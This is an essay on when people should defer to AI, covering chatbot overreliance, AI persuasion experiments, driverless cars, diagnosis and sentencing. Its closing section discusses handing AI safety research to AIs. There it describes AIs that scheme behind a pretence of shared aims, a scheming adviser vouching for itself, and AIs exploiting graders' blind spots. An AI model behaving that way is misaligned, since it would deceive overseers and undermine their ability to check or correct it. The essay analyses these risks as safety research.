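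Chatbots can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined 36 percent of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6 percent of the time.

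A later experiment also measured accuracy and confidence. Access to the chatbot cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent but raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Participants who gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one consulted the chatbot slightly less and got 17 percent right. They still said "I don't know" only 2 percent of the time. In another experiment, the chatbot's answer appeared automatically, much like AI summaries above search results. Participants without a financial incentive declined to answer only 1 percent of the time.

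These questions were designed to elicit wrong answers, and newer models often correctly answered most of the ones the researchers tried on them. People would seldom lose this much by asking a chatbot. Still, people seem much less likely to consider suspending judgment once they see an answer on the screen.

### When a person and an AI do worse than the AI alone

On average, people who work with an AI do better than people who work alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever is better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23.

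How well human-AI teams performed depended largely on whether the human or the AI was better to begin with. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that teams gained 0.46 when the human was better and lost 0.54 relative to the AI when the AI was better. In one example in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. People gained a great deal from the AI, but they overruled it too often or in the wrong places.

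Most of the AI systems in those experiments were simple classifiers that predate modern language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and got similar results.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
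| Human and AI together, compared with the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Human and AI together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The margins of error overlap, so the larger loss in 2026 does not mean that teams have got worse. Few experiments tested the AI on its own, so the loss is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, and those experiments may be unusual. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. But two largely separate sets of studies, on different kinds of AI, both show a loss.

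Across studies, teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense. If an AI drafts a contract and a lawyer negotiates it, the lawyer has fewer chances to replace a good answer with a worse one than if both had to answer every question.

Conversation with an AI may also help. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. People alone got 55.5 percent right. The stronger model, GPT-4o, got 71 percent right alone, and people working with it scored higher still. The weaker model got 39 percent right alone but still raised people's scores by an estimated 16 percentage points. People improved even on questions that the AI could not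 answer alone, so they were not simply copying it.

Riedl and Weidmann then analysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but could not reply. Wherever the AI was wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. People with advice captured only 21 to 38 percent of the gain available to someone who always knew whether to choose their own answer or the AI's. Being able to question an AI may explain the difference between the two datasets, but they also differed in tasks, people and systems. To test this explanation, an experiment would need to give the same people the same questions with and without the chance to reply.

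People who were better at inferring the AI's knowledge worked with it more effectively, although they were no better at solving problems alone. The best solo problem solvers were not always the best at working with AI, so an organisation's top specialist may not be the best person to supervise it.

### Reasoning that looks like understanding

Many language models now show users a chain of thought, the text a model generates before answering, or a summary of it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this can make a model seem more authoritative than it is. Phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the model look as if it can think and judge. If users also believe it is more objective or intelligent than they are, they have a reason to defer to it. But the displayed steps may not match the process that produced the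 answer.

Lack and colleagues make a conceptual argument, but they cite evidence from medicine. Nearly every kind of explanation accompanying AI advice has influenced how much weight clinicians give it, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. In one study, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on skin conditions, explanations from language models increased automation bias in laypeople, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

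On this account, people defer because they think the AI is superior, and its resemblance to a human only makes deference possible. Some evidence fits this account. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people who attributed emotions and feelings to an AI took slightly less of its advice, and that those who thought it was conscious took no more than others. But the Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) cites experiments in which the more human an AI seemed, the more people overestimated its accuracy and the less they checked its answers. Perhaps people defer more to an AI when it seems clever, but not when it seems emotional.

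Lack and colleagues want developers to stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers. But a doctor who sees only a diagnosis cannot tell whether the AI overlooked a drug or misread a date. The better policy depends on how often people use displayed reasoning to find errors and how often it leads them to drop a justified doubt. Researchers could measure both by showing people the same right and wrong answers with and without the reasoning.

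### Loss of skill

People who rely on AI may get worse at the task themselves. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors performing colonoscopies at four Polish centres. Before the centres began using AI to help spot growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in about 28 percent of patients. Afterward, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell to about 22 percent.

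That is a serious drop if a decline in the doctors' skills caused it. But the study was observational and compared two periods of a few months each, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. It also cannot show whether the doctors had lost the ability to see adenomas or had just become less attentive when the AI was off. A reminder might fix inattention, whereas lost ability would require practice.

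Students who use AI may never acquire a skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. The effect varied with age and supervision. Calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had not caused a similar decline, perhaps because students still had to work out how to solve the problem.

Other evidence is mixed. The Behavioural Insights Team cites a study of 666 people in which frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking, though this may be because people who dislike effortful thinking use AI more. It also reports that radiology trainees became more accurate and consistent with AI and correctly overruled its mistakes. In experiments on creative work, language models improved people's results in the short term, but people sometimes performed worse without them afterwards.

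Losing a skill such as long division matters little if the AI is always available and nobody needs to check it. It matters much more for doctors and others who are legally expected to supervise AI, because they need the skill most when the AI fails.

### Persuasion by AI

An AI can also change people's minds by arguing with them, even when they aren't seeking its advice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and human persuaders discussed British policies with members of the public by text. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how much each persuader changed these ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

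| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. AI also raised more money than human canvassers. When people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years.

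AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people barely noticed which persuaders made more of them (the correlation between the share of false claims and people's sense that their partner had lied was 0.05). Giving people arguments to judge may therefore protect them less than one would hope, at least when the arguments come too quickly to check.

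When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Persuasion also requires people to talk about the subject, which they may rarely do in everyday life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the topic naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

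The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The covert effect could easily be zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a broader scale of attitudes, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but basic income came up in only two or three conversations per person over the eight weeks. It never came up for 40 percent of the group, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app.

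Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with paid conversations probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a company would have to persuade people openly, which regulators and users could notice. The contrast may be somewhat smaller than 21 to 1, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that most of it would fade within months. Some people also bring up politics themselves, and a voter who asks a chatbot which candidate to support gives it a chance to persuade that the covert chatbot seldom had.

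### What helps people tell good advice from bad

Many interventions change how often people follow an AI without making them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Explanations seem to be one of these. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more when it explained its advice. This is consistent with the medical studies in which explanations didn't help people detect errors, because if an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their average score, even if they also follow more of its mistakes.

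Showing people how confident the AI is could help them decide when to check its answers. In a 2020 experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little if a person has no better answer and no other way to check.

Making people slow down has had some success in reducing overreliance on AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people wait for the AI's advice, request it, or give their own answer first. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people liked the most effective designs least, so a company that wants to keep its customers has little reason to adopt them. Extra time alone may not be enough. When Shaw and Nave compared a 30-second limit with unlimited time, they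 found no reliable difference in how well people distinguished the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. People with unlimited time still followed 75 percent of the wrong answers.

Feedback combined with money produced the clearest improvement. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

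| | Followed right answers | Rejected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback or payment | 88% | 20% |
| Feedback and payment | 92% | 42% |

Participants became better at using good advice and rejecting bad advice, though they still followed most of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of money. Feedback probably mattered, since money alone did much less in the experiments on film questions. But immediate feedback requires someone to know the right answer. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was cancer, and a judge may never find out whether a prisoner denied parole would have reoffended. Training on old cases with known outcomes could partly substitute for immediate feedback.

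Giving people some control over the result can make them less likely to reject good advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Limiting the changes to a few points would also limit the damage from a bad override.

### Does distrust reduce reliance?

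People who trust AI more tend to rely on it more. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, each standard deviation of extra trust in AI was associated with 1.6 times the odds of consulting the chatbot. Among people who consulted it, the same increase in trust was associated with 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. However, the researchers measured trust after the puzzles, so the trust people reported may partly reflect how they had just used the chatbot.

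Whether people use AI advice depends on more than trust. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, most people who had equal confidence in the model and the human chose the human. National polls also find that many Americans use AI for research without trusting it much. Being able to check an answer may protect people from wrong answers better than distrust does. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a reasoning test were much less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers.

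Distrust also has a downside, which grows as AI improves. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people without a time limit who used the chatbot at most once solved 52 percent of the puzzles. Those who used it more often solved 80 percent when it was right and 20 percent when it was wrong, an average of 50 percent, so avoiding it made almost no difference. If the chatbot had been right 90 percent of the time and people had used it the same way, the frequent users would have solved 74 percent.

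## Whether AI should decide where it decides better

People who overrule a more accurate AI often make the results worse, so it might be better not to let them. A hospital could let its diagnostic AI decide who needs surgery, or a city could admit only cars that drive themselves. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. In some domain, AI makes fewer errors than the people who now decide.
2. The errors that researchers count capture what matters about those decisions.
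3. People who can override the AI make the results worse.
4. Where lives are at stake, the safer procedure is the right one to use.
5. AI should therefore make the decisions in that domain, without a person approving each one.

The conclusion is that the hospital should delegate the decision to the AI rather than hand over control, because it could still switch the AI off if its results got worse. Yet only 3 percent of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll would rely on an AI alone for a medical scan, even if it had proved more accurate than a human. Most of the rest probably object to something other than its accuracy.

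### Does AI make fewer errors?

AI clearly beats people in some recent comparisons and ties with them in others. The diagnosis figures below come from Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the driving figures from the driverless taxi company Waymo, and the forecasting figures from Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026).

| Task | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
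| Correct diagnoses, very hard cases | 83% | 36% |
| Correct diagnoses, more typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |
| Crashes with an injury, per million miles | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| ForecastBench score (50 for always answering 50-50, 100 for perfection) | 68.8 | 68.9 |

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that Microsoft's system had to work towards each diagnosis step by step. It chose which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to an answer. The physicians were generalists who could consult reference materials. All the cases were simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish how patients would fare. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

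The very hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which tends to publish cases because they are unusual. A generalist would normally send such a patient to a specialist, so the 47-point gap probably overstates what a hospital would gain. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, and the AI still led by 33 points. The Boston study of an OpenAI model used real patients' records, but Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the study tested second opinions, not real-time decisions or patient management.

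Waymo's cars drove 271 million miles on real roads without a human driver up to June 2026 and had about 180 crashes that injured someone. Average human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance in the same areas, so Waymo had 82 percent fewer. Waymo had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

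This is the company's own analysis, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require, and anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, also studied about 50 million of Waymo's earlier miles. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes and 68 percent fewer crashes of any kind that a person would normally report to the police.

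Both studies compare Waymo with the average driver, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would gain less by switching, though nobody knows how much less, because there are no good records of how many miles sober people drive. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, and the cities it covers get little snow. Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to compare deaths alone. Americans have slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, so ordinary drivers would have had only about three over the same distance.

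The best AI systems now forecast roughly as well as the best people. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Harford cautions that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answer different ones today, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the questions' difficulty.

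The forecasting site Metaculus compares human and AI forecasters directly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines. AFP reported that AI agents finished first and second.

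Equal accuracy alone does not justify deferring to AI, but its lower cost may. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters takes weeks and charges thousands of dollars. Most organisations would never hire one, so they are choosing between an AI and an ordinary forecaster, who averages 62.8 on ForecastBench. They would still need to choose the AI carefully, because a team of all 274 bots in the Metaculus comparison lost to the professionals by 12 points per question.

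None of these comparisons covers exactly the decisions that a particular hospital or ministry would delegate, which is a good reason to test the AI there first. But few hospitals know how often their own doctors are wrong, so a fair trial would have to measure the doctors too.

### What error counts leave out

An AI can make fewer of the errors researchers count and still be worse at the job. Arya Rao and colleagues tested 21 language models on 29 standard medical cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that all of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90 percent of the time, but did poorly at listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors need that list early so they can rule out the dangerous possibilities first. Better measurement can partly solve this problem. HealthDay's *large language models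 perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Rao and colleagues devised a score covering five areas of clinical reasoning.

Most questions in forecasting contests are about what will happen, but a decision-maker needs to know what would happen under each option. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Cities that hire more police may have more crime the following year because crime was already rising when they hired, so a mayor could not conclude from the forecast that hiring police causes crime. The institute is studying this problem with a strategy game because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

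A good record on most subjects may not carry over to every subject. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, but AI solved one in September.

Making a decision can also be valuable in itself. Harford argues that planning exercises are useful partly because they bring experts and decision-makers together to think through possible futures, and a government that bought its forecasts would lose that benefit. This matters much less in medicine, since a doctor's deliberation does not in itself help a patient with a blood clot. People may do badly on unmeasured goals too, so such goals are not by themselves a reason to prefer human decisions.

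An AI can make fewer errors than people overall but more errors for some groups. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 900 from a large group and 100 from a small one, and its doctors misdiagnose 10 percent of each group. An AI misdiagnoses 5 percent of the large group and 20 percent of the small one. It makes 65 errors in total and the doctors make 100, but the small group's errors double from 10 to 20. If the hospital used the AI for the large group only, there would be 55 errors, fewer than either the AI or the doctors would make alone. Unequal errors can therefore be a reason to use an AI for some patients rather than none, if the hospital can tell which patients it diagnoses less accurately than doctors do.

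Sometimes there is no such solution. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The program's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true, as these made-up figures show.

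| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rated high risk | 600 | 200 |
| High-risk defendants who reoffend | 420 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Low-risk defendants who reoffend | 80 of 400 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 180 of 500 (36%) | 60 of 700 (9%) |

The ratings mean the same thing in both groups, but a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in Group A. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect prediction can avoid both kinds of inequality. A human judge who predicts reoffending has the same problem. Which inequality is worse is a moral question that a lower error rate does not settle.

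A fault in one widely used system can cause failures everywhere at once, whereas doctors make different mistakes at different times. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

A good record is weak evidence that an AI is safe from such failures if they are rare. Imagine an AI that saves 800 lives a year across a country's hospitals but has a 1 percent chance each year of a failure that kills 50,000 people. The expected loss is 500 lives a year, so the AI does more good than harm. If the chance is 2 percent, the expected loss is 1,000 lives a year and the AI does more harm than good. Ten years without a failure would barely help to tell these cases apart, because the chance of such a run is 90 percent in the first case and 82 percent in the second.

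Operators can make large failures less likely by releasing updates to a few hospitals first, keeping the old version ready and buying from more than one supplier. A shared system also has an advantage over separate people, since engineers can correct a mistake in a whole fleet of cars with one update, while each new driver has to learn not to tailgate.

### When a human override helps

People are most likely to improve on the decisions of an AI that usually decides better than they do when they know something it doesn't, such as a drug missing from a patient's records. Similarly, a minister may know that the government is about to announce a tariff, which a forecasting bot couldn't have read about.

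A passenger in a driverless car rarely has such information and would have only a second or two to use it. IIHS also warns that drivers who supervise partly automated cars can get bored and stop paying attention, and that many trust the technology too much. Giving the passenger a steering wheel for emergencies might therefore cause more crashes than it prevents.

Even Waymo's cars can request more information about their surroundings from a remote worker when they meet something unusual, so Waymo's crash record is that of cars with human help available. A hospital could do something similar by letting doctors add facts to a patient's record and run the AI again, without letting them change its diagnosis. This would use what doctors know and avoid most of their bad overrides. It works less well when a doctor cannot put the information into words, such as when an experienced clinician feels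 that a patient looks sicker than the test results suggest.

Overriding an AI can also help even when it adds errors, if some errors are much worse than others. Suppose doctors can order a scan for a patient whom the AI considers healthy, but cannot cancel a scan that the AI recommends. Among 1,000 patients, they order 30 extra scans and find two cancers. They are wrong 28 times out of 30, so if we judged only by the number of errors, we would remove their power to order scans. Most patients would probably prefer 28 unnecessary scans to two missed cancers.

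Hospitals can find out which overrides to keep by recording what the AI recommended, what the doctor did and why, and what happened to the patient. They would need to repeat this as the AI improves, because an override that helps now may do harm later. If hospitals remove overrides, doctors who stop making decisions may, over time, lose the skill to notice when the AI has gone wrong.

### Accountability, consent and the claim to a human decision

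Refusing to use a safer system leads to deaths and injuries. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about three more crashes with injuries per million miles than its cars do. Waymo also cites modelling in which the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has an obvious interest in that result, but the logic is sound as long as early crashes don't provoke a ban that delays the better cars.

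Still, people do not always choose the safest procedure, and it is not obvious that they should. A city could prevent many deaths by limiting all traffic to 15 miles an hour, but hardly any city does, because people also care about getting places quickly. Greater safety is a strong reason to let AI decide, but other reasons could outweigh it.

A court cannot hold an AI accountable by punishing it, as it could a careless driver. Legislators could instead make the company that runs a driverless car, or the hospital that uses a diagnostic AI, liable for any harm the AI causes. Companies can usually pay more compensation than individual drivers, and they can fix the system. Requiring a doctor to approve each decision may achieve less, because a doctor with 30 seconds per case would take the blame without much control over the outcome. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position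 a "moral crumple zone".

To hold companies accountable, regulators also need to know how their systems perform. American companies must report their self-driving cars' crashes but not the miles those cars drive. IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS concludes that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of self-driving cars.

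**Consent.** Someone who refuses an AI's help with their own diagnosis mostly risks their own health, so a hospital has good reason to respect that choice, even if it is unwise. Drivers who refuse driverless cars also put other people at risk. Pedestrians have not agreed to share the road with driverless cars, but the same is true of drunk drivers. Waymo's cars had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than average human drivers would have had, so banning the cars would endanger pedestrians more than allowing them.

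A patient or a defendant may think that a person should decide their case even if an AI would decide it better. Part of what they want is a chance to raise unusual circumstances, learn the reasons for the decision and challenge them. AI could provide much of this, perhaps more patiently than a busy doctor. They may also want to be judged by someone who can imagine being in their position and has to live with the decision, and it is less clear that AI could offer that.

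The value of having a human decide depends on what is at stake and who bears the risk. If an AI saves more lives than human dispatchers by sending ambulances to the patients who need them most, a patient who insists on a human dispatcher is asking strangers to accept a higher risk of death. A defendant has a stronger claim to a human judge, because the state is about to take away their liberty by force and owes them a justification they can contest.

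### Driving and criminal sentencing

The argument for letting AI decide succeeds when the AI has a better record than people on the real task, that record covers the goals and groups that matter, human corrections make results worse, and large failures are unlikely or easy to contain. It also requires that someone is accountable for any harm, and that nobody's claim to a human decision outweighs the gain in safety. Driving meets most of these conditions, while criminal sentencing meets few.

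| Condition | Driving | Criminal sentencing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what counts as an error | Broad, since nearly everyone wants to avoid crashes | Little, since people disagree about the purpose of punishment |
| Visible results | Crashes are apparent at once | Nobody learns what a prisoner would have done if free |
| Better record on the real task | Yes, on city streets without snow | None, without an agreed measure of a correct sentence |
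| Human corrections | Often too late to help | Judges have time and can hear new information |
| Claim to a human decision | Weak | Strong |

The main remaining concerns about driverless cars are the lack of evidence about deaths, freeways and snow, and the risk that one bad update could affect a whole fleet. These concerns justify expanding driverless services in stages and keeping the power to stop them, but they are a weak case for keeping human drivers on streets where Waymo's cars already do much better.

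A biopsy can show whether an AI diagnosed cancer correctly, so a good record can eventually justify letting it make some diagnoses alone. But a patient who has to choose between a few more months of life and avoiding painful chemotherapy is not making a mistake by choosing either one.

As with other moral questions, an AI scored on how well it matched judges' past sentences would do best by copying their mistakes. Predictions of reoffending are easier to check, at least for people whom courts release, but a court cannot base a sentence on prediction alone. A system that considered only the risk of future crime could lock up a habitual shoplifter who was almost certain to steal again and free a woman who murdered her abusive husband because she was very unlikely to kill anyone else.

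Courts can still use AI for part of the work. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS risk score but not to let it determine the sentence. An AI could also show the judge what sentences other courts imposed in similar cases. A judge who wanted to impose a much harsher sentence would have to explain why, and the defendant could challenge the explanation on appeal.

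## Relying on AI to make AI safe

AI safety research is unusually risky to delegate to AI because mistakes may not be as obvious as a driverless car's crash, and could stay hidden until a much more powerful system misbehaves. Even so, some researchers expect that people will have to leave most of this research to AI, along with much of the strategy for managing AI's dangers.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research at the company, but that humans were still involved and research as a whole had not sped up significantly.

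### Why people might have to defer

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) that avoiding deference to AIs will become uncompetitive and eventually infeasible. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies the risks of misaligned AI. Greenblatt expects that AIs about as capable as top human experts might work more than 30 times as fast. A company that stopped for a month so its staff could think through a decision would then lose the equivalent of 30 months of work at human speed, and a less careful rival might not stop.

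Human approval can also become a formality. Suppose AI agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours. Reviewing each task for ten minutes would require about 200 full-time reviewers, and ten minutes is seldom enough to find a subtle flaw in four hours of work. Reviewers who approve work they have not understood are deferring to the AI, even if their company officially requires human approval.

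Greenblatt also thinks people will eventually be unable to contain a sufficiently capable AI that works against them. From then on, they would depend on its good intentions whether or not they had decided to trust it.

He uses "deference" very broadly. The AIs would do almost all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, deal with outside threats such as reckless rivals and terrorists, and make strategic decisions. In the terms used here, this is delegation, because he wants people to keep the power to correct the AIs or shut them down, and to decide long-run questions such as how to govern the Earth. It could become a handover if people kept that power formally but not in practice.

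The argument for deferring to AI is much weaker if companies and governments can slow down. Greenblatt says that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that getting more time for safety work would be far better. He recommends deferring mainly for developers who cannot get that time. Developers could also defer on only some tasks, for example by letting AIs run experiments while people decide when to build the next model.

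### What would have to go right

AIs used to make AI safe must not be scheming, or secretly pursuing their own aims while pretending to share their developers'. They must also be good at work that is hard to check. An AI might write excellent code, which tests can verify, and still judge badly whether a company should delay its next model. Companies have strong commercial reasons to improve the coding but weaker ones to improve the judgment. They also have little commercial reason to eliminate scheming, because a schemer would look as useful to customers as an honest system.

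Greenblatt thinks it would probably be enough for the AIs to match the judgment of top human experts in AI safety, but those experts disagree sharply. He names four, including Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Nate Soares, a prominent critic of AI companies. He thinks AIs with judgment comparable to theirs would probably all be adequate, though mistakes might make the work take five times as long. His view is reassuring if experiments can settle the experts' disagreements. But if one expert thinks a plan for building superintelligence will work and another thinks it will kill everyone, at least one of them is wrong about the most important decision.

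He suggests combining several experts' ways of reasoning to reduce this danger. But human experts rarely do this. Some join AI companies, others campaign against them, and few compromise, so AIs that learned from them might not compromise either.

The AIs would not have to be perfect at the start. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs are good enough at the job to make their successors better at it. He is fairly confident that something like this exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. If the AIs start out well, he tentatively puts their chance of managing the risks above 90 percent, even with only about a month's lead over less careful developers.

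### Why a less capable system may be safer

A person who relies on an AI for a diagnosis is usually better off with a more capable one. But when an AI will build its own successors, greater capability also makes dishonesty harder to detect and more damaging. Greenblatt therefore prefers to defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, which he expects to be less likely to scheme, easier to oversee during training and less able to seize power.

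A more capable AI would work faster, but people may not gain much from the extra speed. Suppose the safety work would take people five years, and people need six months to prepare any AI for it. An AI that works 20 times as fast as people would then finish in three months, and one that works 500 times as fast would finish within four days. Choosing the faster AI would save less than three months out of nine. The slower AI could also spend some of its time studying whether building the faster one was safe.

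It may be impossible to build an AI that is capable enough to make AI safe without it also becoming far more capable than that work requires. Safety strategy offers little data to learn from, so the AI might have to learn from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts do. An AI with that ability could study far more material than any person and soon become superhuman at many other things. Greenblatt guesses that the work does not require such efficient learning, but he is not confident, and he accepts that his proposal looks substantially worse if it does.

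### Three ways to hand off the work

A developer could give one AI system the whole job of making superintelligence safe. Or it could ask the system only to build a more capable successor that deserves at least as much trust, and let the successor continue the work. It could also start by asking an AI whether that AI is ready for either job. Similarly, a chief executive with an important project could hire someone to run it, hire a recruiter to find that person, or ask a capable friend whether the friend could do either job.

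| Strategy | What the AI does | What people need to know about it |
|---|---|---|
| One-time handoff | Completes the whole job | It is good enough at every part of the job and will stay trustworthy until the end |
| Iterated handoff | Builds a successor and passes the job on | It can assess a system more capable than itself and will not pass on serious flaws |
| Deference to an AI adviser | Advises on whether it is ready for the job | It answers honestly and knows which evidence matters |

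A reasonable standard for all three is that the AI should be safer than the people it replaces. It would have to be more competent than they are at everything the job involves, and at least as trustworthy for as long as the job lasts. People make mistakes and seek their colleagues' approval, so an AI could meet this standard without being perfect.

Competence is easier to test than trustworthiness. Developers could train a model on data that stops at a certain year and see whether it rediscovers the following year's safety results. Greenblatt suggests also using unpublished research, which a model could not have memorised. Trustworthiness is harder to test because a scheming AI would try to pass every test. Several months of good behaviour, which would otherwise be strong evidence of trustworthiness, would be much weaker evidence if the AI could pretend.

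One problem with the adviser strategy is that a scheming AI would recommend itself. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance the AI is scheming. A schemer would always say it was ready, while an honest AI would say so half the time. If the AI says it is ready, the chance that it is scheming rises to 33 percent. A bare "yes" should therefore make the developer more suspicious, and a "no" would be more believable. The adviser helps only if it can give people evidence they can check for themselves.

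### Errors that reviewers miss and successors inherit

An AI can produce research that looks sound but is wrong, even if it isn't scheming. If human graders reward convincing work during training, the AI may learn to convince them. In experiments, people followed most of the wrong answers chatbots gave them, even on short puzzles, so they could easily miss a flaw in a long argument about AI strategy.

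Greenblatt proposes looking for this problem in fields where experts can judge the results. Developers might ask a model that had not seen the answers to redo several years of research in string theory. They could also train models with deliberately poor grading and then assess their work more carefully. If the work was much worse than the poor graders had thought, the real system might be exploiting its own graders' blind spots. An AI that is going to work alone for five months could first spend a one-month trial on a harmless project.

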